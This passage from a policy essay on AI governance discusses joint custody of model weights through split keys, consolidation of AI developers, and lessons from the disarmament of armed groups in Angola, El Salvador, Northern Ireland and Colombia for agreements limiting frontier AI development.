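It gives the five parties the values for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 118 and 152, and then erases the original numbers. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three parties can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. For the first three, the calculation is

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Two parties can draw a curve through their points for every possible key, so they can't tell which key is right. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so the size of a part reveals nothing about the key. *FLSSM* (2025) gives the general rule that a formula requiring *t* parts needs *t* − 1 random numbers.

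Rebuilding the key would give the whole key to whichever computer rebuilt it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each party do some of the decryption with its own part of the key. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes how a coordinator can combine these partial results without anyone having the whole key.

How many parties must consent is a political choice. Suppose Alder, Birch, their two governments and a neutral body each hold one part. With a threshold of three, Alder, its government and the neutral body could use the model even if Birch and its government objected. A threshold of four would require at least one party from each side to agree. But either side could block every use, and losing any two parts would make the weights permanently unusable.

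The main weakness of split keys appears after everyone has consented. The chips then decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. The other parties can refuse further requests, but they can't take back a copy. The model therefore needs to run somewhere trustworthy, such as a data centre that both sides guard. Scher and Thiergart stress that another party must be able to verify that such security works against insiders.

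Researchers have tried to compute on secret data without decrypting it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a system in which three sites combined encrypted contributions to a medical survival model, and all three had to help decrypt each combined result. The answers matched an unencrypted calculation to within two trillionths. But this was a small statistical model, and nobody can yet do the same for a trillion weights at a practical speed.

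Another approach is to divide the weights so that several parties must take part every time the model runs. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much training it would take to replace a missing part. The amount depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position in the model.

A simple three-of-five version would divide the model into ten equal pieces and give each piece to a different trio of parties. Any three parties would together have the whole model, while any two would lack one piece. But two dishonest parties would have nine tenths of the weights and might be able to train a replacement for the rest. This is much weaker protection than a split key, where two parts reveal nothing about the key.

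*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) demonstrates a related system that splits a model's layers between servers. Its largest language model had 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth of Alder's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers have done relatively little work on using split models for shared control.

For now, split keys suit a retired model better than one in daily use. A dangerous old model could stay encrypted for years, and the parties would need to decrypt it only rarely, for example to check whether a suspect service is running a copy. Even then, Birch would have to trust that Alder hadn't kept an unencrypted copy.

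### Mergers that change only the owner

Ordinary business deals can also bring AI assets under fewer owners. In February 2026, Elon Musk announced that his AI company xAI would merge with his rocket company SpaceX, creating a business valued at $1.25 trillion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Musk wanted the merger to help xAI build more powerful systems.

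The merger of SpaceX and xAI did not reduce the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX wasn't one. If it worked as Musk intended, it gave xAI more resources to race against the others.

A change of ownership does not in itself affect where the weights are stored or who can access them. The companies do not have to delete duplicate copies, admit inspectors or adopt a higher security level unless the deal or a regulator requires it. A merger can weaken security if it gives the new parent company's staff access to the weights.

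Merging two frontier developers could make more difference, because the merged company could close some sites and put its best security team in charge of the rest. But it would have to choose to do this, and the two developers could make many of the same improvements without merging.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

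Under the charter's promise, OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was responsible and close enough to success, and would work out the details case by case. The charter does not say whether assistance would include handing over weights or chips, or whether OpenAI would stop training its own models. If two companies had similar promises and were equally close to AGI, each could wait for the other to stop competing.

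*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, doesn't mention the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this doesn't commit the company to stop competing. Desmarais reported that the change meant OpenAI was no longer willing to step aside. But the company hadn't formally withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website in late June.

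Rivals can't rely much on the promise, whatever its formal status. Altman reportedly told staff in October that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to competitors (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*).

### Competition law, investors and staff

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to act together, even if they remain separate companies. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs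 treat these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

These are only allegations, and the complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. It argues that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to cooperate. A law requiring them to slow down or share a custodian would weaken that argument, which is one reason a voluntary agreement may need government backing. Brundage, who notes that he isn't a lawyer, also suspects parts of his plan would need special permission.

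Investors also have claims on the assets. In early 2026, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI's business and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned 26 per cent, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Microsoft also has commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. A clause would have ended those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI, but according to Willison (2026), the clause appeared to end in April. A custodian that took over OpenAI's weights would therefore have to deal with Microsoft's rights as well as OpenAI's.

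OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its board must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. This could help the directors defend a decision to join a shared project. But Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests, and the structure doesn't require the board to give up a valuable model. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, which would give many more people a financial stake in the companies keeping their weights.

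Staff may be the hardest asset to consolidate, because they can leave and take their knowledge with them. Amodei left OpenAI over concerns about its safety standards and now runs Anthropic, its closest competitor. HotNews.ro's *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*, citing Reuters, reports that Altman told employees to speed up work on a rival product in late 2022 after learning that Anthropic was building a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Researchers with safety concerns about a merged project could also start another company, and only limits on compute would stop them from training a competing model.

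## What happened when armed groups were asked to disarm?

Disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR) programmes became a regular part of peacemaking after the Cold War. In the Uppsala Peace Agreement dataset, 36 per cent of agreements from 1989 to 1999 contain DDR provisions, compared with 59 per cent of those from 2000 to 2005.

### The three stages

The UN publishes its guidance in a series of manuals, the Integrated Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration (DDR) Standards. They repeat the official definitions from a May 2005 note by the UN secretary-general (United Nations, 2019).

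Disarmament means collecting, recording, controlling and disposing of fighters' weapons, ammunition and explosives, and often those of civilians too. Demobilisation is the formal discharge of fighters from an army or armed group. It usually starts in a temporary centre or camp and ends with short-term help, such as cash, food and transport home. Reintegration is the slow process in which former fighters gain civilian status and find work that can support them. It happens mostly where they settle and has no fixed end.

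The United Nations manual *Disarmament* (2022) lists what should be in place before a programme begins: a ceasefire or peace agreement, enough trust in the process, parties willing to take part and a minimum of security. It requires disarmament to be voluntary, because taking weapons by force can leave one group exposed and restart the fighting. Disarmament usually comes first, but the order can change if fighters need to see some benefits of peace before they will give up their weapons.

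Many wars never meet these conditions. The United Nations' *IDDRS Framework* says disarmament may not be the best way to control weapons where fighting continues and nobody has signed or carried out an agreement. Under *The UN Approach To DDR* (2019), people who leave an armed group can get help even while the war goes on. *Introduction To The IDDRS* warns that DDR alone can't resolve a conflict or prevent violence.

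### How a weapon is handed in

Fighters often report first to a pick-up point near their own positions and away from towns and villages. Their leaders and the UN agree on the place beforehand. Staff there check that the weapons are unloaded, search everyone for ammunition and take the group under guard to an assembly site, also called a cantonment site.

Gathering fighters in camps makes them easier to protect, count and supervise. But camps are expensive, can become targets, and may turn into permanent settlements if the programme falls behind. The alternative is for a mobile team to drive to the fighters. Fewer armed people then move around the country, but the team is harder to protect and has to carry the weapons away by road.

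At the site, commanders identify their fighters one at a time. Each fighter leaves any explosives outside, unloads the weapon under supervision and hands it over. Staff record its make, model, calibre and serial number along with the fighter's name. They give the fighter a receipt and attach a coded tag to the weapon so they can track it until it is destroyed.

The United Nations allows 15 to 20 minutes to process each person. At that rate, a site with ten teams working eight hours a day would need 31 to 42 days to process 10,000 fighters. Planners want to move quickly because a stalled process leaves thousands of fighters waiting in camps.

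Collected weapons are still dangerous if someone can steal them. Guards should lock them in racks. Staff should count them and check at least a tenth of the serial numbers every week, and check every serial number every six months. A count alone would miss a swap of working rifles for broken ones. If someone swapped 20 of 1,000 rifles, one weekly check of 100 serial numbers would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one swap.

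The UN prefers to destroy collected weapons as soon as possible, usually by cutting them up, while an outside party watches. Governments sometimes ask to keep the weapons for their own forces, which saves money but gives one side in the war the other side's weapons.

The procedure is also designed around individual fighters. A fighter may bring a rifle, but a mortar or an armoured vehicle usually belongs to the group and may never be handed in. The UN therefore advises negotiators to agree separately on what will happen to heavy weapons and hidden stores.

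### Joining a national army

A peace agreement may bring some rebel fighters into the national army, which gives them jobs and gives their side some protection against that army. The parties have to decide how many fighters will join, what ranks they will hold and who will command them. The United Nations' *DDR and Security Sector Reform* (2023) recommends linking these questions to the political and economic parts of the peace agreement, because positions in the army also give each side power.

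Plans to merge rival forces into one army can fall short of their target size. Mozambique's 1992 agreement set the size of the new army at 30,000, half from each side, but only about 12,000 joined before the 1994 elections because most soldiers wanted to go home. A merger can also fail later if former rebels stay loyal to their old commanders. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, rebels who had entered the army in 2009 mutinied in 2012 and formed a new armed group, the M23.

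### Why disarming is dangerous

Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Most of the other civil wars ended when one side destroyed or expelled the other, or forced it to surrender.

Walter, a political scientist, attributes the difference to what happens after a peace agreement is signed. Two states can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, but the sides in a civil war have to live in one country, usually with one army, so at least one of them must give up the force that has protected it.

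Suppose a government offers its rebels seats in parliament and land for their fighters, and the rebels would rather accept than go on fighting. While they are armed, the government has a reason to keep its word, because breaking it would restart the war. Once they disarm, that reason is gone. The government may be sincere when it signs, but it cannot prove that it, or its successor, will still be sincere when the rebels are helpless. The rebels therefore refuse a bargain that both sides want. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

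Disarming in small steps helps because each side can stop if the other does. It doesn't remove the problem, since at some step the weaker side loses the ability to go back to war. The United Nations tells its planners to expect a rush of people near the end of a disarmament programme, partly because some groups hold back fighters and weapons until then to protect themselves.

Walter's solution is for an outside power to promise to protect whoever disarms. In her cases from 1940 to 1990, negotiations always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the treaty and usually failed if none did. She thinks the promise is believable only if the outsider has its own interest in keeping it, has enough force to punish a violation, and shows that it is willing to do so. Walter's *Committing to Peace* extended the analysis to every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992. She again found that few of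 these wars ended in a settlement without active outside help, and added that the parties also need guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government.

Mark Peceny and William Stanley dispute the need for foreign force in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* (2001). The wars in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Guatemala all ended by agreement, although no foreign army was ready to defend those who disarmed. Peceny and Stanley argue that the former enemies came to trust each other by adopting liberal rules and practices, such as open elections and respect for civil rights, and that foreigners helped mainly by promoting these changes.

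If they are right, a disarmed group may get enough protection from courts, voters and a reformed police force. But these protections take time to build, and the group is most exposed at the start. Walter's evidence may also overstate how well guarantees work, because outside powers choose which agreements to guarantee and may prefer the ones that already look promising.

### Angola: an election before the armies had gone

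Angola's government and the UNITA rebels signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991, after sixteen years of civil war. They agreed to gather their troops at assembly areas, discharge most of them and form a joint army of 50,000 before a national election in September 1992. The UN sent about 350 unarmed military observers to a country more than twice the size of France. The observers were to verify that the two sides were monitoring each other, and had no enforcement powers.

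The work soon fell behind schedule. Many government soldiers left the camps, where food was short, while UNITA kept most of its units together. The government meanwhile moved some of its soldiers into a new paramilitary police force. Both old armies formally ceased to exist on 27 September, two days before the voting began. The new joint army had fewer than 10,000 soldiers at that point.

President José Eduardo dos Santos won just under 50 per cent of the vote, and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, won 40 per cent. The UN judged the election generally free and fair. Savimbi called it fraudulent, and his generals walked out of the joint army in early October. By the end of the month there was heavy fighting in the capital. The next two years of war may have killed 300,000 people.

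The timetable put the election, when the temptation to return to fighting would be greatest, before the end of disarmament. Only one side could win the presidency, and the loser still had an army with which to contest the result. A later election might have avoided this, but only if UNITA had used the extra time to disband its units, and its behaviour in the camps gives little reason to think it would have.

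A second agreement in 1994 shared out government posts and brought in about 7,000 UN troops, which looks much closer to what Walter recommends. Savimbi again kept much of his force, and full-scale war returned in 1998. The UN troops were not there to fight whichever side broke the agreement, so they were not the kind of guarantee she describes. The war ended in 2002, after the government's army killed Savimbi.

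### El Salvador: the store in Managua

El Salvador's government made peace with the FMLN, a coalition of five guerrilla groups, in January 1992. The FMLN was to disband its fighters a fifth at a time. In return, the government would transfer land, remove abusive officers from the army and create a civilian police force. When the government delayed these steps, the FMLN delayed disbanding the next group of fighters, and the UN had to negotiate new dates. By mid-December 1992, the FMLN had formally ceased to be an armed force, and it later told the UN that it had declared all its weapons.

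On 23 May 1993, an explosion at a car repair shop in Managua, the capital of neighbouring Nicaragua, exposed a large store of weapons that included surface-to-air missiles. The FPL, one of the FMLN's five groups, admitted that the weapons were its own. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali called the store the most serious violation of the peace agreement so far.

The FMLN then disclosed more than a hundred other stores in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras, and by August the UN had confirmed the destruction of their contents. According to UN figures, the hidden weapons made up about 30 per cent of the FMLN's arsenal. Observers had missed them during more than a year of verifying the disarmament, and learned of their mistake by accident.

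The peace survived. The FPL's leaders said they had kept the weapons because they did not trust the army, and the evidence suggests they wanted protection against an attack and had no plan to launch one. Some politicians wanted to suspend the FMLN as a party. Boutros-Ghali warned that this could damage the whole peace process, and the party stayed legal on condition that it gave up all its weapons. It contested the 1994 elections and won the presidency in 2009. Salvador Sánchez Cerén, the FPL's wartime commander, became president in 2014.

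By mid-1993 the army had shrunk, a new police force was being trained and the FMLN had an election to prepare for. The FMLN needed the missiles much less than when it hid them, and it now had much more to lose by keeping them. If the explosion had happened in early 1992, the same discovery might have ended the agreement.

### Northern Ireland: witnesses in place of photographs

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set a target of two years for disarming Northern Ireland's paramilitary groups. The largest of them, the Provisional IRA, took more than seven. Unionist politicians were unwilling to share power with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, while the IRA still had its weapons, and the IRA would not do anything that looked like surrender.

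Much of the solution lay in how disarmament was carried out and described. The IRA put its weapons "beyond use" in secret, in front of an international commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, rather than handing them to the British state. The United Nations now lists "putting weapons beyond use" as a term its staff may use where "disarmament" would suggest defeat.

Confidence grew in stages. In June 2000, former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa inspected some of the IRA's hidden weapons stores, and they returned later to check that nobody had removed anything. The commission witnessed the first act of disarmament in October 2001 and two more in the next two years, but told the public very little about any of them.

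In July 2005, the IRA ordered all its units to end the armed campaign and give up their weapons. On 26 September, the commission announced that it had seen the IRA put very large quantities of arms beyond use and that it believed these were the entire arsenal. The Catholic priest Alec Reid and the Methodist minister Harold Good also watched and confirmed the account.

The commission could certify what it had seen destroyed, but it relied on the IRA's word and a comparison with uncertain British and Irish intelligence estimates for its belief that no IRA arms remained. It later received reports from security sources in Northern Ireland that some IRA members had kept guns. Irish police had no such intelligence, and the commission stood by its conclusion.

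Ian Paisley, the leader of the largest unionist party, complained that there were no photographs and no published inventory. The public did have to take the witnesses' word. But in May 2007, his party went into government with Sinn Féin. By then the IRA had observed a ceasefire for almost ten years and Sinn Féin had accepted the police service. Both probably did as much to persuade unionists as the certificate.

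### Colombia: leaders who could not deliver everyone

Colombia's government signed its final peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla movement, in November 2016. Fighters gathered in 26 zones and camps, where a UN mission registered their weapons and locked them in containers. The fighters had handed in more than 7,000 personal weapons by late June 2017.

This time the agreement dealt with hidden stores from the start. The FARC gave the UN the locations of its caches, many of them in remote jungle, and UN teams emptied about 750 of them. By September, the mission had collected almost 9,000 weapons and some 38 tonnes of explosives. Colombian authorities took over the search of the sites the teams had not reached. Some of the weapons were later melted down for a memorial in Bogotá.

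Weapons collection went fairly well, and most of the roughly 13,000 people who entered the programme have stayed out of armed groups. But part of one FARC unit, the First Front, had rejected the peace process before the signing and kept its guns. In August 2019, Iván Márquez, formerly the FARC's chief negotiator, announced in a video that he and other commanders were returning to war. They accused the government of betraying the agreement. Within a few years, the dissident groups had several thousand members, many of whom had never belonged to the FARC.

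When the FARC left the areas it had controlled, the state was slow to arrive, and other armed groups moved in. These groups could pay recruits with money from cocaine and illegal gold. More than 400 former fighters have been murdered since the agreement. Walter's argument centres on the fear of such killings, but most of the killers were members of armed groups, not of the army that had signed the peace. Protecting former fighters therefore required a government that could control the countryside, and a government promise of restraint would not have been enough.

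### What happened to individual fighters

The four cases show how disarmament can go wrong or recover, but not whether a programme made a difference to the people in it. To find that out, researchers need to compare fighters who received help with similar fighters who didn't.

*Demobilization and Reintegration* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2007) was one of the first studies to compare former fighters who had gone through a demobilization programme with those who hadn't. It surveyed 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone, where more than 70,000 people had gone through a UN-backed programme by the end of the civil war in 2002, and used statistical matching to compare people with similar backgrounds. Participants were no more likely than non-participants to have found work, to have been accepted by their neighbours or to trust democratic politics. A fighter's past mattered more, and those from units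 that had badly abused civilians had the most trouble being accepted.

The programme may have helped despite this result. About 90 per cent of fighters had enrolled, so the comparison group was small and probably unusual. Some may have stayed away because they already had a job or a family to welcome them. The programme could then have helped its participants a good deal but only brought them up to the level of people who had never needed it. Humphreys and Weinstein cautioned that finding no evidence of an effect does not show that there was none.

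A contract dispute in Burundi made a better comparison possible. After the civil war of 1993 to 2004, the World Bank paid several organisations to deliver reintegration benefits to former rebels. The dispute made one organisation start almost a year late, so about a third of the former fighters had to wait for a reason unrelated to their own prospects. *Reintegrating Rebels Into Civilian Life* (Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii, 2013) surveyed both groups in the summer of 2007, while the late group was still waiting.

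The benefits reduced the share of former fighters living in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points and moderately improved recipients' prospects of earning a living. Recipients were also slightly more likely to say that they preferred civilian life to fighting. But Gilligan and colleagues found no sign that they were more satisfied with the peace process or thought better of the government. Designers of these programmes had generally assumed that former fighters with an income would also come to support the political order, but this did not happen in Burundi, at least over this short period.

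The economic gains may not last either. *Buying Peace*, by Olivia D'Aoust, Olivier Sterck and Philip Verwimp, followed rural households in Burundi after a later round of demobilisation, in 2009. Cash payments raised spending in the former rebels' households at first, and their neighbours benefited too. But households of rebels who had received similar payments several years earlier no longer showed an advantage.

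The strongest design is an experiment, because chance alone decides who gets help. Blattman and Annan's *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion* reports one in Liberia with 1,123 men they considered at high risk of returning to violence. Most were former fighters, and many lived by illegal mining or by tapping rubber on occupied plantations. A program offered some of them, chosen by lottery, several months of farm training with counselling, followed by tools and supplies. Blattman and Annan had reason to doubt that this would work, because the men were better at violence than at farming and had few useful contacts in peaceful trades, even though poor people often earn high returns when they are given skills or equipment.

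Fourteen months after the programme, men who had accepted the offer farmed more, earned about 12 dollars a month more and spent about a fifth fewer hours on illegal work, though few gave it up altogether. The experiment coincided with a war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and 2011, when recruiters were looking for experienced fighters in Liberia. Men in the programme were less interested in going to fight.

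Because of a supply problem, some men did not receive the second part of their equipment and were told to expect cash later. These men reduced their illegal work and their contact with recruiters the most, apparently because leaving for the war would have cost them the payment. Training without equipment or money seemed to do little. A series of payments that depend on good conduct may therefore work better than one generous package at the start.

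### Did DDR keep the peace?

Later reviews have found little more evidence of this quality. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025), a research organisation that specialises in field experiments, drew mainly on experiments and natural comparisons like the one in Burundi. It concluded that rigorous evidence about what works in reintegration is still limited and depends heavily on local context. Experiments on how to stop a peace agreement from collapsing are even rarer, since nobody can assign some countries to disarm and others to keep fighting.

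The studies in Sierra Leone, Burundi and Liberia measured incomes, attitudes, acceptance and illegal work. They could not measure whether DDR prevented another war, because the people they compared lived in the same country under the same peace. If a programme reassured everyone and cut the risk of renewed war from 40 to 20 per cent, fighters who received its benefits and fighters who missed out would both face the lower risk, and a survey comparing them would find no difference. A programme could also raise incomes while the peace agreement collapsed.

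Comparing whole countries is no easier. Sierra Leone has stayed at peace since 2002, but it had British soldiers and up to 17,000 UN peacekeepers as well as a DDR programme, and its rebels had largely lost the war. The United Nations' *The role of DDR in peacebuilding and sustaining peace* credits DDR with contributing to stability, reconciliation and decent work. That is plausible, and the results from Burundi and Liberia support the claim about work. The best evidence for the claim about stability is still the history of particular agreements, in which disarmament was only one of many things that happened.

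## Where does the comparison with armed groups hold, and where does it fail?

Most writers who look for precedents for an AI agreement choose nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. A search found no published work that applies the record of DDR to AI developers, although some writers borrow the idea of the commitment problem. Most of the parallels and contrasts below are therefore new, untested inferences. Hatz argues that comparing two very different cases can still be useful, because it can show why a policy would not transfer.

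### Fear of going first

Rebels who hand in their weapons can no longer punish a government that breaks its word. Alder would be in a similar position if it deleted its best model or gave up its chips while Birch still had its own.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this argument to rival states. He thinks the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would more likely than not become too powerful for anyone to hold it to its earlier promises. Even if it sincerely meant to share the benefits, its rivals could not rely on its goodwill, so they might attack before it succeeded. One commenter who had looked into the question put the chance of such an advantage below 10 per cent, mainly because a nuclear deterrent is hard to defeat. If the commenter is right, a state that fell behind during a slowdown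 would have less to fear.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a race to superintelligence could provoke a war or produce a system that nobody controls, so each state would rather hold back if the other did too. They call this a trust dilemma. Suppose each state scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If Alder's government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds, so inspections can help just by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. But if racing alone scored 5, as it might for a company that expects to win all the customers, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and an agreement would also need penalties.

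In one way, disarming first is less dangerous for a developer than for a guerrilla army. Alder could switch off its chips under an inspector's seal and restart them the day it caught Birch cheating, whereas a guerrilla army can't reuse rifles that a disarmament team has cut up. If Alder had also put an encrypted copy of its model into joint custody, it might avoid ten weeks of retraining, provided the custodians released the key. But being able to restart helps little if Birch's model is already building its own successor, because even a few weeks' delay could then matter.

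### Hidden stores

Armed groups often hold something back until they trust the peace, and developers and states would probably do the same. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that governments might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming, or refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. As in El Salvador, they might do this to protect themselves, so discovering one hidden store would not have to end the agreement.

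How much a hidden share matters depends on the asset. The FMLN hid about 30 per cent of its arsenal. If Birch hid 30 per cent of its 50,000 chips, those chips would need 33 weeks for a training run that all 50,000 could finish in ten. If it hid one of 1,250 copies of its weights, it would still have the whole model.

Discovering hidden copies of model weights also does less to restore trust than discovering hidden weapons. When the FMLN led the UN to its other arms stores, it lost weapons with each store that inspectors destroyed. Birch could surrender a hidden copy and be no weaker if it kept another, so Alder would have little more reason to believe that the surrendered copy was the last.

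A hidden model might do AI research, so a small violation could grow into a large advantage, whereas buried rifles rust and don't help anyone design better ones. The danger can also increase while everyone complies, because training keeps getting more efficient. DDR planners have no equivalent problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Alder's original run was 120 times the limit in the MIRI group's draft treaty. At the slowest of those rates, a permitted run could produce an equally capable model in a little over four years, and at the fastest in about 14 months.

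### Splinter groups and departing staff

Members of a group sometimes reject an agreement their leaders sign, as the FARC's dissidents did. AI companies split too. Anthropic, for example, was founded by people who had left OpenAI. If Alder agreed to stop training larger models, researchers who disagreed could join a developer that hadn't signed.

An inventory could reveal that a dissident had left the FARC with a rifle, but not that a researcher had left Alder knowing its methods, because Alder would still have them. However, the researcher would need thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while the dissident could go on fighting with that rifle. Limits on compute should therefore contain a breakaway AI team better than collecting weapons contains a breakaway armed group.

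Barnett adds that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. He discusses the option of regularly interviewing researchers about their work. Interviews would fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to take part, and would matter much less if AI systems did most of the research.

Armed groups that never sign a peace agreement can cause as much trouble as those that split from a group that did. Other armed groups moved into areas that the FARC had left. Similarly, if Alder withdrew a model or stopped improving it, its customers could move to an open-weight model from a developer outside the agreement.

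### Who could guarantee the agreement?

Walter's solution for civil wars was an outside guarantor with the force and will to punish violations. If Alder and Birch are companies in one country, their government has the force and the courts to apply it. But the government is hardly neutral, because it may want the most capable models for itself, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

Nobody has comparable power over the United States and China. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that even if states could reliably detect cheating, those that complied could not enforce a pause on a sufficiently large and powerful government. Barnett thinks leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be willing to punish violators. That may be true, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres would still be dangerous.

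An outside body could still act as a witness, as the international commission did in Northern Ireland. It could count chips, guard a shared site or hold part of a key. Many governments have not accepted even this much. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

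Without a guarantor, each state's main protection is its ability to resume its own work if a witness reports that the other has cheated. Destroying most of the chips would remove that protection. One aim of DDR is to make a return to war as difficult as possible, but an agreement between rival states may need to leave both able to resume development.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests that rivals can cooperate without disarming if they face a common threat. In one of its examples, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-long civil war to resist the Japanese invasion, and both kept their armies. They went back to war with each other after Japan's defeat. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and that not everyone sees superintelligence as a threat. The example therefore offers some hope of starting an agreement, but not much hope of keeping it for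 decades.

### Lawful owners and useful machines

AI companies have registered offices, auditors and customers. A government can order them to open their premises to inspection, which no government could do to the FARC. They also have property rights and lawyers, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* describes leading AI laboratories as actors that can alter global security faster than states can design rules. For two companies in one country, the practical problem may be closer to regulating banks than to ending a war. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a developer could split a training run among several cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold, just as people split bank transfers.

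Companies will also want to keep their equipment because most of what it does is harmless. The UN prefers to destroy collected weapons, and society loses little when it does. Alder's 50,000 training chips cost about 1.6 billion dollars at 2025 prices and could serve hospitals or universities, so they are more likely to stay in use under supervision. Inspectors would then have to keep returning to the data centre, whereas a destroyed rifle needs no further checks.

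AI chips should be easier to count than the weapons in most civil wars. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that there were about a billion firearms in the world in 2017, roughly fifty for every frontier AI chip in Epoch's count. An H100 chip cost about 31,000 dollars in 2025, far more than an ordinary assault rifle. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory, whereas many weapons in a civil war have passed through several countries with no surviving record. Rifles also work for decades, while AI chips soon wear out and have to be replaced with new ones from the same factories.

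### What would developers and researchers do instead?

Fighters are more likely to stay out of a war if they have another way to earn a living. The equivalent for a developer is a business that can survive without racing to build more capable models.

The simplest source of income is existing models, which Scher and colleagues' draft would let developers keep selling. Barnett expects this to make a limit cheaper and more acceptable. A limit on everyone might even help Alder keep its customers, because its model would become outdated more slowly. That advantage would disappear if developers outside the agreement kept improving their models.

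Developers could also do other work, such as safety research, tools for particular industries or models for narrow scientific purposes. Barnett wants research restrictions to cover only work that increases AI's general abilities. That work will be hard to separate from the rest, since a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

Companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to accept restrictions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), write that companies have joined restrictive groups to earn higher prices, avoid exclusion from valuable markets and get state help with the cost of compliance. But they propose using these rewards to get companies to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. That would be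 a much smaller sacrifice for companies than giving up the next generation of models.

In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that rewards between rival states work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. This fits the experiment in Liberia, where men who were still owed money changed their behaviour most. A developer might likewise respond better to a yearly allocation of chips or a renewable government contract than to one large payment at the start. But the results from Burundi suggest that such rewards might not change its opinions, and a company that complied for the money could keep lobbying to end the limit.

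The hardest thing to offer developers is a share in whatever replaces the race, which could be a seat in a joint project or a promise that development will resume on agreed terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a limit with a fixed first period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for development to continue safely. DDR programmes, by contrast, don't plan to return fighters' weapons. A planned restart lets developers expect to resume their work, but it also gives them a reason to keep a hidden copy of their model weights until the limit ends.

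The terms would also have to settle who is ahead when development resumes. *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay that takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as its model, considers either freezing each company at its present level or letting the others catch up with the leader. If Alder is ahead, a freeze would preserve its lead and give Birch little reason to sign, while letting Birch catch up would remove much of the lead Alder hoped to keep. Hatz reports a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. By one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

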